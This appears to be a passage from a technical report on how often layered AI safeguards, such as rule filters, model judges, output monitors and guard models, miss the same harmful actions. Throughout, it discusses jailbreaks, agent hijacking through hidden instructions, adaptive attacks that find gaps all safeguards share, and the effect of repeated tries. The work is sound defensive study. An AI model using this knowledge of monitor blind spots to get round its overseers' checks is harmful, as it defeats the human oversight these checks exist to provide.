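*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, 27 never failed in a million cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, against 115 predicted. This comparison understates the overlap, because a case counts once however many programs fail on it. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents made this mistake, including agents from different companies, and it appeared in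 all three programming languages.

Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a vote among three failed 131 times. About 68% of possible three-program votes never failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, in which 12 language models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. On average, 66% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The figure rose to 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Majority votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and votes among five achieved 44%. When all three programs came from one model, the share was only 27%. Varying the prompt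 made almost no difference.

These calculations assume that a problem's ordinary tests are all equally hard, and make the same assumption about its edge cases. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that differences in difficulty are enough to make programs fail together, so part of the overlap may have nothing to do with similarities between the AI models. Whatever the cause, no combination of models did better than the best single model, GPT-OSS. Among programs that had passed a basic screening, 98% of GPT-OSS's were fully correct, while votes that combined it with the next-best partner were correct 97% of the time.

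### Rules and judges that guard AI agents

Unlike these programs, a safety check only has to recognise harm. Yang measured the overlap in misses among checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. The test used 1,119 labelled actions from three collections. Of these, 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed and 180 deserve a warning. Yang counted misses on the actions that should be blocked.

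The checks were the pattern-matching rule layer described earlier and four model judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The judges received each action without its human-written description, because the description often named the threat. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks.

Opus alone missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. The next table shows the results of adding a second check that could also block actions. A "review" verdict counts as a catch.

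| Check added to Opus | Its own misses | Joint misses predicted by independence | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 75 (13.4%) | 7.9 (1.4%) | 7 (1.3%) |
| Haiku | 59 (10.5%) | 6.2 (1.1%) | 29 (5.2%) |

The rule layer is less accurate than Haiku, but it stopped 52 of the 59 actions that Opus missed, while Haiku stopped only 30 of them. By the formula in the previous section, the miss correlation is about 0.43 for Opus and Haiku and very slightly negative for Opus and the rules.

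The other pairs followed the same pattern. With "review" counted as a miss, the six correlations between judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.60, and all were statistically significant. The four correlations between the rules and a judge ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and none was significant.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang also expresses each joint miss rate as a number of **multiplication-equivalent layers**. This is the number of independent checks, all with the same miss rate, that would let through the same share of harmful actions. If $P$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the checks' own miss rates (for two checks, the square root of their product), the number is

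$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}.$$

Two checks that miss cases independently count as exactly 2 layers. For the judges Haiku and Opus, $g$ is 0.105 and $P$ is 0.052, so together they count as 1.32 layers.

If the misses overlap completely, the formula gives 1 only when the checks have equal miss rates. Suppose one check misses 5% of harmful actions and another misses 50%, including everything the first misses. The pair misses 5%, so the second check adds nothing, but the formula gives 1.62. Yang therefore reports this minimum, the value under complete overlap, alongside each result. In the next table, "review" counts as a miss.

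| Checks | Joint misses out of 560 | Equivalent layers | Layers if misses overlapped completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Pairs of judges were equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09. The rules combined with any one judge let through fewer harmful actions than all four judges together.

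The number of layers measures how much the checks' misses overlap, not how many harmful actions the checks stop. Two independent checks that each miss half of all harmful actions count as two layers, but a quarter of the actions get past both. The rule layer was similarly weak on the collection of cloud and database actions, where it missed 53%. Even if its misses had been independent of a judge's, it would have let through about half of the actions the judge missed.

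When Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with fixed model versions, individual miss rates changed much more than the overlap in misses. Sonnet 5 had missed 95 harmful actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5, so it seems to have been much stricter. Pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules paired with a judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

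The gap narrowed on another research team's collection of risky shell commands, where every check missed most of the cases. Yang rescaled these results so that 0 means two checks' misses overlap completely and 1 means they are independent. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, while the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49. Rules and judges can share many more misses when a test is hard for both.

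### Judges from different companies

Using judges from different companies did little to reduce shared misses in Yang's tests. Pairs that combined GPT-5.5 with a Claude model were worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers, slightly more than the 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude models. This difference is uncertain because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the exact model version or settings.

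Yang then added a judge from DeepSeek, with full records on two of the three collections. Pairing it with any of the other four judges gave the equivalent of only 1.26 to 1.34 layers. The pair with GPT-5.5 had the lowest value, 1.26, even though the two models have different makers and Yang collected their verdicts separately. Pairing DeepSeek's judge with the rule layer gave 1.83.

Earlier research on language models found a similar pattern. According to Yang, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when models from different vendors both get a case wrong, they give the same wrong answer most of the time. This is informative when there are several possible wrong answers. But two checks that both miss a harmful request always give the same wrong answer, which is to allow it, so the finding can't be converted into a correlation between the checks' misses.

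A second study, *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), is more directly relevant to model judges. Yang cites its finding that models which share more errors are worse at overseeing one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adds that the study used a measure of shared mistakes that corrects for chance, and that the overlap grew as models became more capable. If that holds for safety checks, replacing two judges with more capable ones would reduce the number of cases both miss by less than their individual miss rates suggest.

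In programming contests, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models shared fewer failures with other models than weak models did, apparently because they avoided simple errors that many weak models made. Programs written by the same strong model still often failed together. The two studies measured different things on different tasks, so it is unclear whether better judges will share more or fewer misses.

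### How much of the overlap comes from hard cases?

Two judges may miss the same action because it is hard for any judge to catch, or because their training gave them the same blind spot. A designer might fix a shared blind spot by adding a judge with different training, but that judge would still struggle with actions that all judges find hard.

To separate the two causes, Yang gave each action a difficulty score, the share of other checks that missed it, leaving out the pair under study. If the pair's misses no longer overlap among actions of equal difficulty, difficulty can explain the overlap. The answer depended heavily on which checks supplied the score:

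| Checks used to score difficulty | Share explained if "review" is a catch | Share explained if "review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rules | 31.8% | 48.1% |

Including the rules lowers the share because their misses are a poor indicator of which actions are hard for a judge. Using only judges can inflate the share, because if all four have the same blind spot, the two outside the pair will also miss the actions in it, and those actions will be scored as difficult. Yang concludes that the share cannot be determined from the data and that the unexplained remainder does not prove a shared blind spot.

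Some of the harmful actions hide a command, for example by encoding it, but there was no evidence that this creates a blind spot shared by several judges. Both judges in a pair missed these actions less often than other actions of similar difficulty. But no pair had more than three such shared misses, so the test was weak.

The same ambiguity affects a finding by Li and colleagues, which Zhang cites in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026). Fourteen AI systems that chose actions for agents made errors concentrated on the same 141 situations. Zhang concludes that the errors are properties of the situations and not random noise. The repetition does rule out noise, but systems with similar training could also make errors in the same situations because of what they learned.

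### Why a correlation near zero does not prove independence

Yang detected no tendency for the rules and the judges to miss the same actions, but could not establish that their misses were independent. With only 7 to 14 joint misses per pair, a moderate association could easily go unnoticed.

Yang therefore ran an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any association large enough to matter. For each rule–judge pair, the test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that the judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses one they caught. A ratio of 1 means independence. To pass, a pair's whole 90% confidence interval had to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed, and three had too little data to pass even if the ratio had been exactly 1. The interval for the rules and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10.02.

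All four pairs passed a looser test requiring a correlation between −0.30 and 0.30. But GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed, despite an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang had stated in advance that if an obviously overlapping pair of judges passed, passing the test could not establish independence.

Combining the three collections may also have hidden some overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses. The rules missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions in the cloud and database collection. Yang's correlations imply that Haiku, Sonnet and Opus missed only 4, 3 and 1 of them, counting "review" as a catch. In the other two collections, the rules missed about 6%, while these Claude judges missed 12% to 19%. The rules therefore missed a larger share than the judges in the first collection and a smaller share in the other two, which lowers the correlation in the combined data.

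Comparing actions only with others from the same collection removes this effect. The odds ratios for the four rule–judge pairs then ranged from 1.74 to 3.96. Ratios above 1 suggest some overlap, but none of these was statistically significant. Pairs of judges had much higher ratios, from about 7 to 43. Still, the rules and judges probably share more misses than the combined figures suggest. In the largest collection, with 344 of the harmful actions, rule–judge pairs were worth 1.66 to 1.82 layers.

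A designer can rely less on the near-independence if the system handles mostly one kind of action, because its traffic would resemble a single collection more than the combined test. The designer should then expect the checks to miss the same cases more often than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, unless a test on that kind of action shows otherwise.

### What a check adds to the others

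Developers usually report how well a check performs alone, and Yang tested whether this predicts how much it adds to a chain. The four judges form four possible groups of three. For each group, Yang listed the harmful actions that all three judges missed and counted how many an additional check would stop. The totals below count "review" as a miss and add up the four groups, so the same action can count more than once.

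| Additional check | Miss rate alone | Extra actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The fourth judge (average) | 13.3% | 22 |
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| Simple blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and a fourth judge are about equally accurate when used alone, but the rules stopped almost four times as many extra actions. The three Claude judges all missed the same 32 actions. The rules would stop 28 of these, and GPT-5.5 would stop 13.

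The extra cloud rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but made the chain as a whole no safer. In the cloud and database collection, they caught 15 actions that the original rules had missed, but all four judges already caught all 15. Measuring the rule layer alone would not have revealed this overlap.

The blocklist works differently from a judge, but it can add only a little because it misses six in seven harmful actions. It still added more to the groups of judges than the cloud rules added to the existing rule layer. To be useful, an extra check has to catch a good share of the actions that the other checks miss, and neither high accuracy nor a different method guarantees that.

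These results come from one rule layer and one set of extra rules. They show that accuracy alone can be misleading, but not that new rules usually duplicate what judges already catch.

### When "review" counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, the other judges on between 2 and 17, and the rules on 3. How to score these answers therefore mattered most for GPT-5.5, and it changed the five conclusions mentioned earlier:

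| Result | "Review" is a catch | "Review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of GPT-5.5 alone | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Miss correlation of GPT-5.5 with each other judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Comparisons in which the rules and a judge significantly beat two judges, in the largest collection | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra actions GPT-5.5 stops after the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers, GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

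Yang describes all five as reversals, but some are changes of degree. For example, under either rule GPT-5.5 stops some actions that the three Claude judges miss. The largest change is in GPT-5.5's own miss rate. Counting deferrals as catches makes it by far the most accurate judge, while counting them as misses puts it close to Opus, at 10.9%.

Whether deferrals count as catches or misses also affects how one judges a mix of vendors. GPT-5.5 seems to have noticeably different weaknesses from the Claude models if deferrals count as catches, but much of that difference disappears if they count as misses. GPT-5.5 was less sure about many of the actions that the Claude judges wrongly allowed, but it deferred on them rather than blocking them.

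The true miss rate usually lies between the two figures, because human reviewers catch some of the harmful actions deferred to them. If they stopped 80% of those that GPT-5.5 deferred, its miss rate would be 3.1%. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study doesn't show which figure is more realistic. A company that knows how well its reviewers perform can do this calculation if the test records deferrals separately from catches.

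### OpenAI's checks on prompts and answers

OpenAI reports how often its monitors for GPT-5.6 flag high-risk content in the user's prompt, in the model's answer, and overall. The first three columns below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

| | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Overall recall | Missed overall | Missed if independent | Best-stage limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
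| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 5.2% | 1.3% | 10.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 19.4% | 5.1% | 20.2% |

The last three columns are valid only if "overall" means the share flagged by either check and all three figures refer to the same test items. The second condition would fail if the prompts and answers came from different sets of conversations. The numbers are consistent with both conditions, but OpenAI does not define "overall" or publish how many items both checks missed.

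On this reading, the two checks miss the same item about four times as often in both areas as they would if their misses were independent, but the prompt check adds much less in cybersecurity. In biology, it catches about half of what the answer check misses. In cybersecurity, the answer check misses 20.2% of items, and the prompt check catches only 0.8 percentage points of that, or about one missed item in 25. The correlation between the checks' misses is 0.39 in biology and 0.82 in cybersecurity, where the highest possible value is 0.87. By Yang's measure, the two checks count as 1.35 layers in biology and 1.10 in cybersecurity.

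Some overlap is expected because both checks belong to the same two-tier system and an answer usually concerns the same subject as its prompt. If the topic classifier or the safety reasoner gets one wrong, it may well get the other wrong. That does not explain why the overlap is so much greater in cybersecurity. One possible reason is that whether cybersecurity work is harmful often depends on intent, which may be equally unclear from the prompt and the answer, but OpenAI's figures cannot confirm this.

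The test items were also unusually difficult. OpenAI combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and artificial examples of behaviour it had not seen in use. Miss rates in ordinary use may therefore be lower, and the overlap may also differ. OpenAI's later *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a model that is harder to jailbreak, but gives no new recall figures for the monitors.

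OpenAI does try to reduce shared failures elsewhere in the system. It trains GPT-5.6 to refuse dangerous biology requests and trains the classifiers separately, "to decorrelate our safeguards". It is hard to tell whether this works because the OpenAI system card reports the two safeguards on different test sets. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, so it failed on 5.7%. Multiplying that by the monitors' 5.2% miss rate gives a joint miss rate of about 0.3%, but only if the test sets are comparable and the separate training made the failures fully independent. Even with comparable test sets, the separate rates would allow a joint miss rate anywhere from zero to 5.2%.

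## Does the limit hold when inputs change or an opponent adapts?

The best-stage limit holds on any set of inputs, provided that the miss rates are measured on the same set. An opponent can choose inputs that the test did not contain, so the miss rates from the test may not apply. The limit still holds for the miss rates on the chosen inputs, but every stage may miss all of them, which would make the limit 100% and therefore uninformative.

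### Miss rates depend on the inputs

A stage's miss rate depends on the inputs it receives, so Yang's rule layer could miss 52.9% of the harmful actions in unfamiliar areas even though no one was trying to evade it. An opponent can deliberately send only the kinds of request that a stage handles worst.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, therefore recommend measuring defences separately for each type of attack. Their example is a pair of intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer network for signs of a break-in. If a share $P(C_i)$ of attacks is of type $i$, and the two systems miss shares $m_{A|i}$ and $m_{B|i}$ of that type, then together they miss at most

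$$\sum_i P(C_i)\,\min\big(m_{A|i},\,m_{B|i}\big).$$

This is the best-stage limit, applied within each type and then averaged. In the following example, a blocking chain of a filter and a judge receives equal numbers of harmful requests on three topics. (The rates are invented.)

| | Account theft | Fraud | Stalking | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the filter | 2% | 40% | 30% | 24% |
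| Missed by the judge | 26% | 4% | 21% | 17% |
| Best-stage limit by topic | 2% | 4% | 21% | 9% |

From the overall rates alone, the chain misses at most 17%. The rates by topic lower the limit to 9%, because the filter does well on the topic where the judge does worst. But both figures assume an equal mix of topics, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that attackers control the mix. If all attackers ask for help with stalking, the limit rises to 21%, even though neither stage has changed.

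A company that cannot predict the mix of topics should use the limit for the worst topic, $\max_i \min_j m_{j|i}$, where $j$ runs over the stages. Here that is 21%. Using only each stage's worst rate, 40% for the filter and 26% for the judge, would give a limit of 26%. This second limit is never lower than the first, and it is higher when the stages are weak on different topics, so keeping the results separate by topic is useful even when planning for the worst case.

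The 21% is still an average over all the stalking requests in the test. An opponent chooses the wording as well as the topic.

### When every stage has a gap

If we keep dividing the topics into narrower types, we end up with single inputs. A rule filter either blocks a particular request or lets it through, so its miss rate on that request is 0% or 100%. A stage's gap is the set of harmful inputs it misses. A stage with any gap has a worst-case miss rate of 100%, even if the gap contains only one request in a billion.

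The best-stage limit survives this change, since the chain's worst-case miss rate cannot exceed the lowest worst-case rate of any stage. But if every stage has a gap, the limit is 100%. What matters then is the set of inputs that lie in all the gaps,

$$G = G_1 \cap G_2 \cap \dots \cap G_n.$$

The chain's worst-case miss rate is 0% if $G$ is empty and 100% if it contains even one input. Two chains whose stages have identical worst-case miss rates can therefore have overall worst-case rates of 0% and 100%. Checking the stages in pairs isn't enough to tell whether $G$ is empty, because each pair of three gaps can overlap without any input lying in all three.

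An escalation chain is easier to defeat, because the opponent needs an input in only one of the gaps.

In a public competition that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, meaning to make them follow instructions hidden in the data they read. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models. But a model's own resistance is only one stage in a chain of safeguards, and other stages might have stopped many of those attempts.

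There is also evidence about whole chains. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute found ways past GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing up to launch. The testers had more access than real attackers would, and OpenAI worked to mitigate the reported cases. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That is encouraging, but failing to find one does not show that $G$ is empty, and less severe jailbreaks may exist.

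Yang's rules and judges were nearly independent on a fixed collection of actions, so that result has no bearing on $G$. Yang warns that near-independence does not protect against someone who aims for the actions that both miss.

### Diversity against a deliberate opponent

Littlewood and Strigini argue that whether backup defences help against deliberate attack depends on the kind of attack. They are responding to a common argument in computer security that backups are useless because whoever defeats one copy can defeat the next. Their example is the 13 root servers of the internet's address system, which can keep the service going if any one of them survives. If each server has its own well-chosen password, breaking into all 13 takes an intruder about 13 times as much work as breaking into one. If all the servers share a software flaw, the extra work is minimal. If corrupting one server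 can subvert the others, each added server gives the intruder another way in.

The same goes for safety checks. An opponent might get past five judges built on one model with hardly more effort than it takes to get past one, but getting past a judge and a filter might mean solving two different problems with one input. Besides separate teams and deliberately different methods, Littlewood and Strigini describe a third way to make defences differ, which is to tailor each one to be strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others. Tailoring is the most promising of the three, but designers have to know where the other defences are weak, and an opponent may find a weakness they don't know about.

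Some security specialists also object to using probabilities for attacks, because attackers act on purpose. Littlewood and Strigini answer that deliberate attacks still involve uncertainty. The attacker is unsure about the system, and the system's owner is unsure who will attack, when and how. To the owner, new kinds of successful attack appear to arrive at random, and one could try to estimate the average time between them.

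This defence of probability covers only the first use of each gap. Once intruders have found a gap, they may use it intensively until someone closes it, as Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge. A chain's miss rate against such an opponent can suddenly jump from nearly zero to nearly 100%. How long an able opponent takes to find a new gap, and how long the company takes to notice and close it, are therefore more informative than the chain's average miss rate.

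Closing one gap is also little evidence that the others are closed. OpenAI's automated search found a jailbreak that initially solved 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with all the safeguards running. After further changes to the safeguards, the same jailbreak solved none. That result applies only to that jailbreak, and a new search could find another that works.

### Repeated attempts

Even without a gap that works every time, an opponent can keep trying. If each try gets past the chain with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

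$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With a joint miss rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one attack gets through is 9.5% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. To keep that chance at 1% over 1,000 tries, the chain would need a joint miss rate of about 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

Real attempts are rarely both independent and equally likely to succeed. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of five hijacking tasks, CAISI repeated each attack 25 times against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results for up to 100 attempts on a later model. The last column of the next table applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

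| Model | One try | Several tries | If tries were independent and equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |

The likely reason for the shortfall is that some goals are much harder to achieve than others. CAISI found large differences in success rates between its five tasks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a model that allows for this. Each harmful request has its own chance of success per try, $\theta$, and a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) describes how $\theta$ varies between requests. The expected share of requests that succeed at least once in $N$ tries is then

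$$1-E\big[(1-\theta)^N\big],$$

which is never more than the simple formula gives for the average $\theta$.

The difference can be large. Suppose 1% of harmful requests get past a chain on one try in ten, and the other 99% never do. The joint miss rate is 0.1%, as before. An opponent who picks one request at random and tries it 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of success, because there is a 99% chance that the request never works. An opponent who will accept any success and picks a new request at random each time has a 63% chance. Calculating the risk therefore requires knowing whether the opponent has a fixed goal, as well as the joint miss rate and the number of tries.

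Tries can depend on one another in other ways. If every stage always gives the same verdict on the same input, resending an input achieves nothing. If the company suspends accounts after several flagged requests, an opponent with no other accounts may not get more tries. An opponent who learns from failures does better with each try, so the formula can understate the danger.

CAISI's tests show that testing an agent only against existing attacks can greatly underestimate the worst-case success rate. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for the agent's model, using one set of tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

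### Seven safeguards under attack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a blocking chain against opponents that adapt to it. The chain had seven safeguards: two filters that look for unusual text, two probes, a guard model trained to recognise harmful content, a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, and an aggregator that runs several altered copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote. For each of 100 harmful topics, a search program used knowledge of the targeted safeguard to look for a prompt that would get a harmful answer.

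Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people confuse three questions about such a chain:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Are the same topics vulnerable behind both safeguards? | Attack each safeguard separately and compare the topics that succeed |
| Do both safeguards miss the same input? | Run the same prompts through both |
| What gets past the whole chain? | Attack the assembled chain |

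Two safeguards can be vulnerable on exactly the same topics and still block every attack when used together. For example, an opponent might be able to get fraud advice past either one, but only with prompts that the other would block. The formula for the joint miss rate requires the correlation between misses on the same input, so the correlation between vulnerable topics cannot be substituted for it.

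For shared topics, the correlations were mostly no higher than those between repeated runs of the same search. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search three times against the model with no safeguard, and the average correlation between two runs was 0.62. The 15 pairs that did not include the guard model had correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Only five of them exceeded the average, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates behind that average differed by up to 0.094. The six pairs with the guard model had much lower correlations because it blocked nearly everything.

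No pair of safeguards therefore shared vulnerable topics detectably more than two runs with no safeguard did. The safeguards may still fail together, because some topics are easier to attack than others with any safeguard or none, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. These differences in difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation among the 15 pairs, but only 34% on a second AI model, which refused more readily.

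The tests with shared inputs gave an even more misleading figure, a correlation of exactly 1 between one filter and one probe. Neither had blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both passed on the unprotected model's answers, but a correlation that high would normally suggest a common blind spot. A high block rate can also mislead. On the second model, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but prevented few harmful answers, because most of the prompts it blocked would not have produced harmful answers anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the same prompts with no safeguard, which exposes both problems.

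The guard model was by far the best safeguard against the first search method. Against a second method, which tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts, it did much worse:

| Share of attacks that succeeded | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% |

The second method's smaller number of tries can explain why it was generally less successful, but not why it did better against the guard model. A company that had tested only with the first method would have put the best-stage limit at 3%, but an opponent with both methods would have got past the guard model in 21% of cases. The best stage in the table also changes with the opponent, since the standing instruction was useless against the first method but better than the guard model against the second. If these rates held on shared inputs, the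 guard model and the instruction together would miss at most 3% under the first method and 7% under the second.

Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength, and its diversity from others, depend on the chain, the opponent and the protected model together. They think the comparison with redundant machinery fails here. The older models of joint failure assume that inputs come from a fixed, possibly unknown distribution, but an opponent can change the distribution after seeing what the safeguards have in common.

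### Separate tests and the assembled chain

To answer the third question, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled chain and compared the result with an estimate from the separate tests, namely the share of topics on which every safeguard had failed. With all seven safeguards, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, against an estimate of 1.7%, too few to tell the two apart. They then removed the guard model and also tried four pairs of safeguards. In all five cases, the estimate was too low:

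| Chain | Estimate from separate tests | Measured | Best safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Two filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| One probe and the instruction | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| One filter and the aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

On the second model, the six safeguards let through 6.3% of attacks, against an estimate of 1.3%.

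Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to safeguards affecting one another, but luck in the search could explain much of it. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on about 74% of topics, but with a correlation of 0.62 between them, both succeed on only 67%. If we treated those runs as tests of two safeguards, we would estimate that the pair admits 67% of attacks, although there are no safeguards and the true figure is 74%. The gap for the two probes, which hardly hindered the search, is almost exactly the same size. Luck is even more likely to lower the estimate when six separate searches must all succeed on the same topic. Whatever the cause, a designer who relied on the estimates would have expected too much protection.

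Three of the four pairs also let through slightly more attacks than their better safeguard did alone, and the pair of filters let through about as many as the better filter alone. These differences are within the margin of error. Even a larger difference would not contradict the best-stage limit, because the search found different prompts for each safeguard and for the chain.

These results come from single-message attacks on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, two small open models from 2023, so the percentages don't show how today's commercial systems perform. The method works only when safeguards fail fairly often, and Alotaibi and Ahmed leave open how to measure shared failures among strong safeguards. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful, and its judgments were uncertain enough to obscure small differences, though not the difference between 3% and 74%.

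In separate tests on Vicuna, at least one of the seven safeguards led to a refusal for 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The full chain refused 83, including 23 that the model had answered behind each safeguard alone. Luck in the search cannot explain these extra refusals, because nobody searched for the harmless prompts. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives, so the others judged different material in the chain than in their separate tests.

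## What happens when one stage changes how another behaves?

Adding a stage can make a blocking chain less safe if it makes another stage less careful. Suppose a human reviewer who works alone misses 5% of harmful requests. The company then adds a filter that misses 30%. The reviewer knows that the filter has already checked every request, relaxes, and now misses 20%. If the two stages' misses are independent, the pair misses 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, which is more than the reviewer missed alone. (The rates are invented.)

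As with the judge that saw the classifier's verdict, the 5% limit set by the best stage in separate tests no longer applies. The stages' rates when both are running give a limit of 20%.

Let $m$ be the filter's miss rate, $r$ the reviewer's miss rate alone, and $r'$ the share of the filter's misses that the reviewer also misses in place. The pair's joint miss rate is exactly $m r'$, so adding the filter helps only if

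$$m\,r' < r.$$

With this filter, the reviewer's miss rate can rise to 16.7% before the pair misses more than the reviewer did alone. With a filter that misses only 10%, the reviewer's can rise to 50%. Shared blind spots alone cannot make the pair worse than the reviewer working alone, but a change in the reviewer's behaviour can.

### Judges that see an earlier verdict

In a blocking chain, a harmful request reaches a later stage only after every earlier stage has wrongly cleared it, so any earlier verdicts the later stage can see for that request are wrong.

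Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured how a wrong earlier verdict affects a model judge. They used 441 items from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. People had labelled each item as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. When GPT-4.1 judged those 222 items afresh, it labelled 21.6% correctly. Telling it only that this was a revision made little difference (23.0%), but when the prompt also included the classifier's wrong label, accuracy fell to 11.3%.

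The same test separates the classifier's influence on GPT-4.1 from the mistakes the two would share anyway. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as the classifier on 65.8% of the items when it couldn't see the classifier's label, and on 81.5% when it could. Testing the two stages separately would therefore have revealed most of this agreement but missed about 16 percentage points of it.

The researchers also attached a wrong label to each of the 219 items that the older classifier had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. When instructed to disregard earlier verdicts, GPT-4.1 was 74.4% accurate with or without the wrong label. But a similar instruction did not help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5, so a company cannot assume that a warning that works on one task will work on another.

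An earlier verdict can also make a judge stricter. In the main experiment, eight models scored 20 texts, with or without a low earlier score in the prompt. Seven models gave lower scores when the prompt included it, by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may be more or less susceptible.

In an escalation chain, the later judge receives only items that the first stage flagged. A judge that leans towards agreeing with the flag would catch more harmful items but also repeat more of the first stage's false alarms.

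### Can more guards mean less security?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear facilities hurried to add guards. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. He argued that an extra guard might be working for the attackers, that guards might do less because they expect others to act, and that an organisation that feels safer might take more risks.

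The second reason, which Sagan calls social shirking, is the one that resembles the relaxed reviewer. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes how Sagan illustrated it. A single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so that six guards have none left. Bunn compared this with models in which each new guard leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. If the guards' failures are otherwise independent, the models give these results for the whole force:

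| Number of guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard leaves 85% | Each new guard leaves 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

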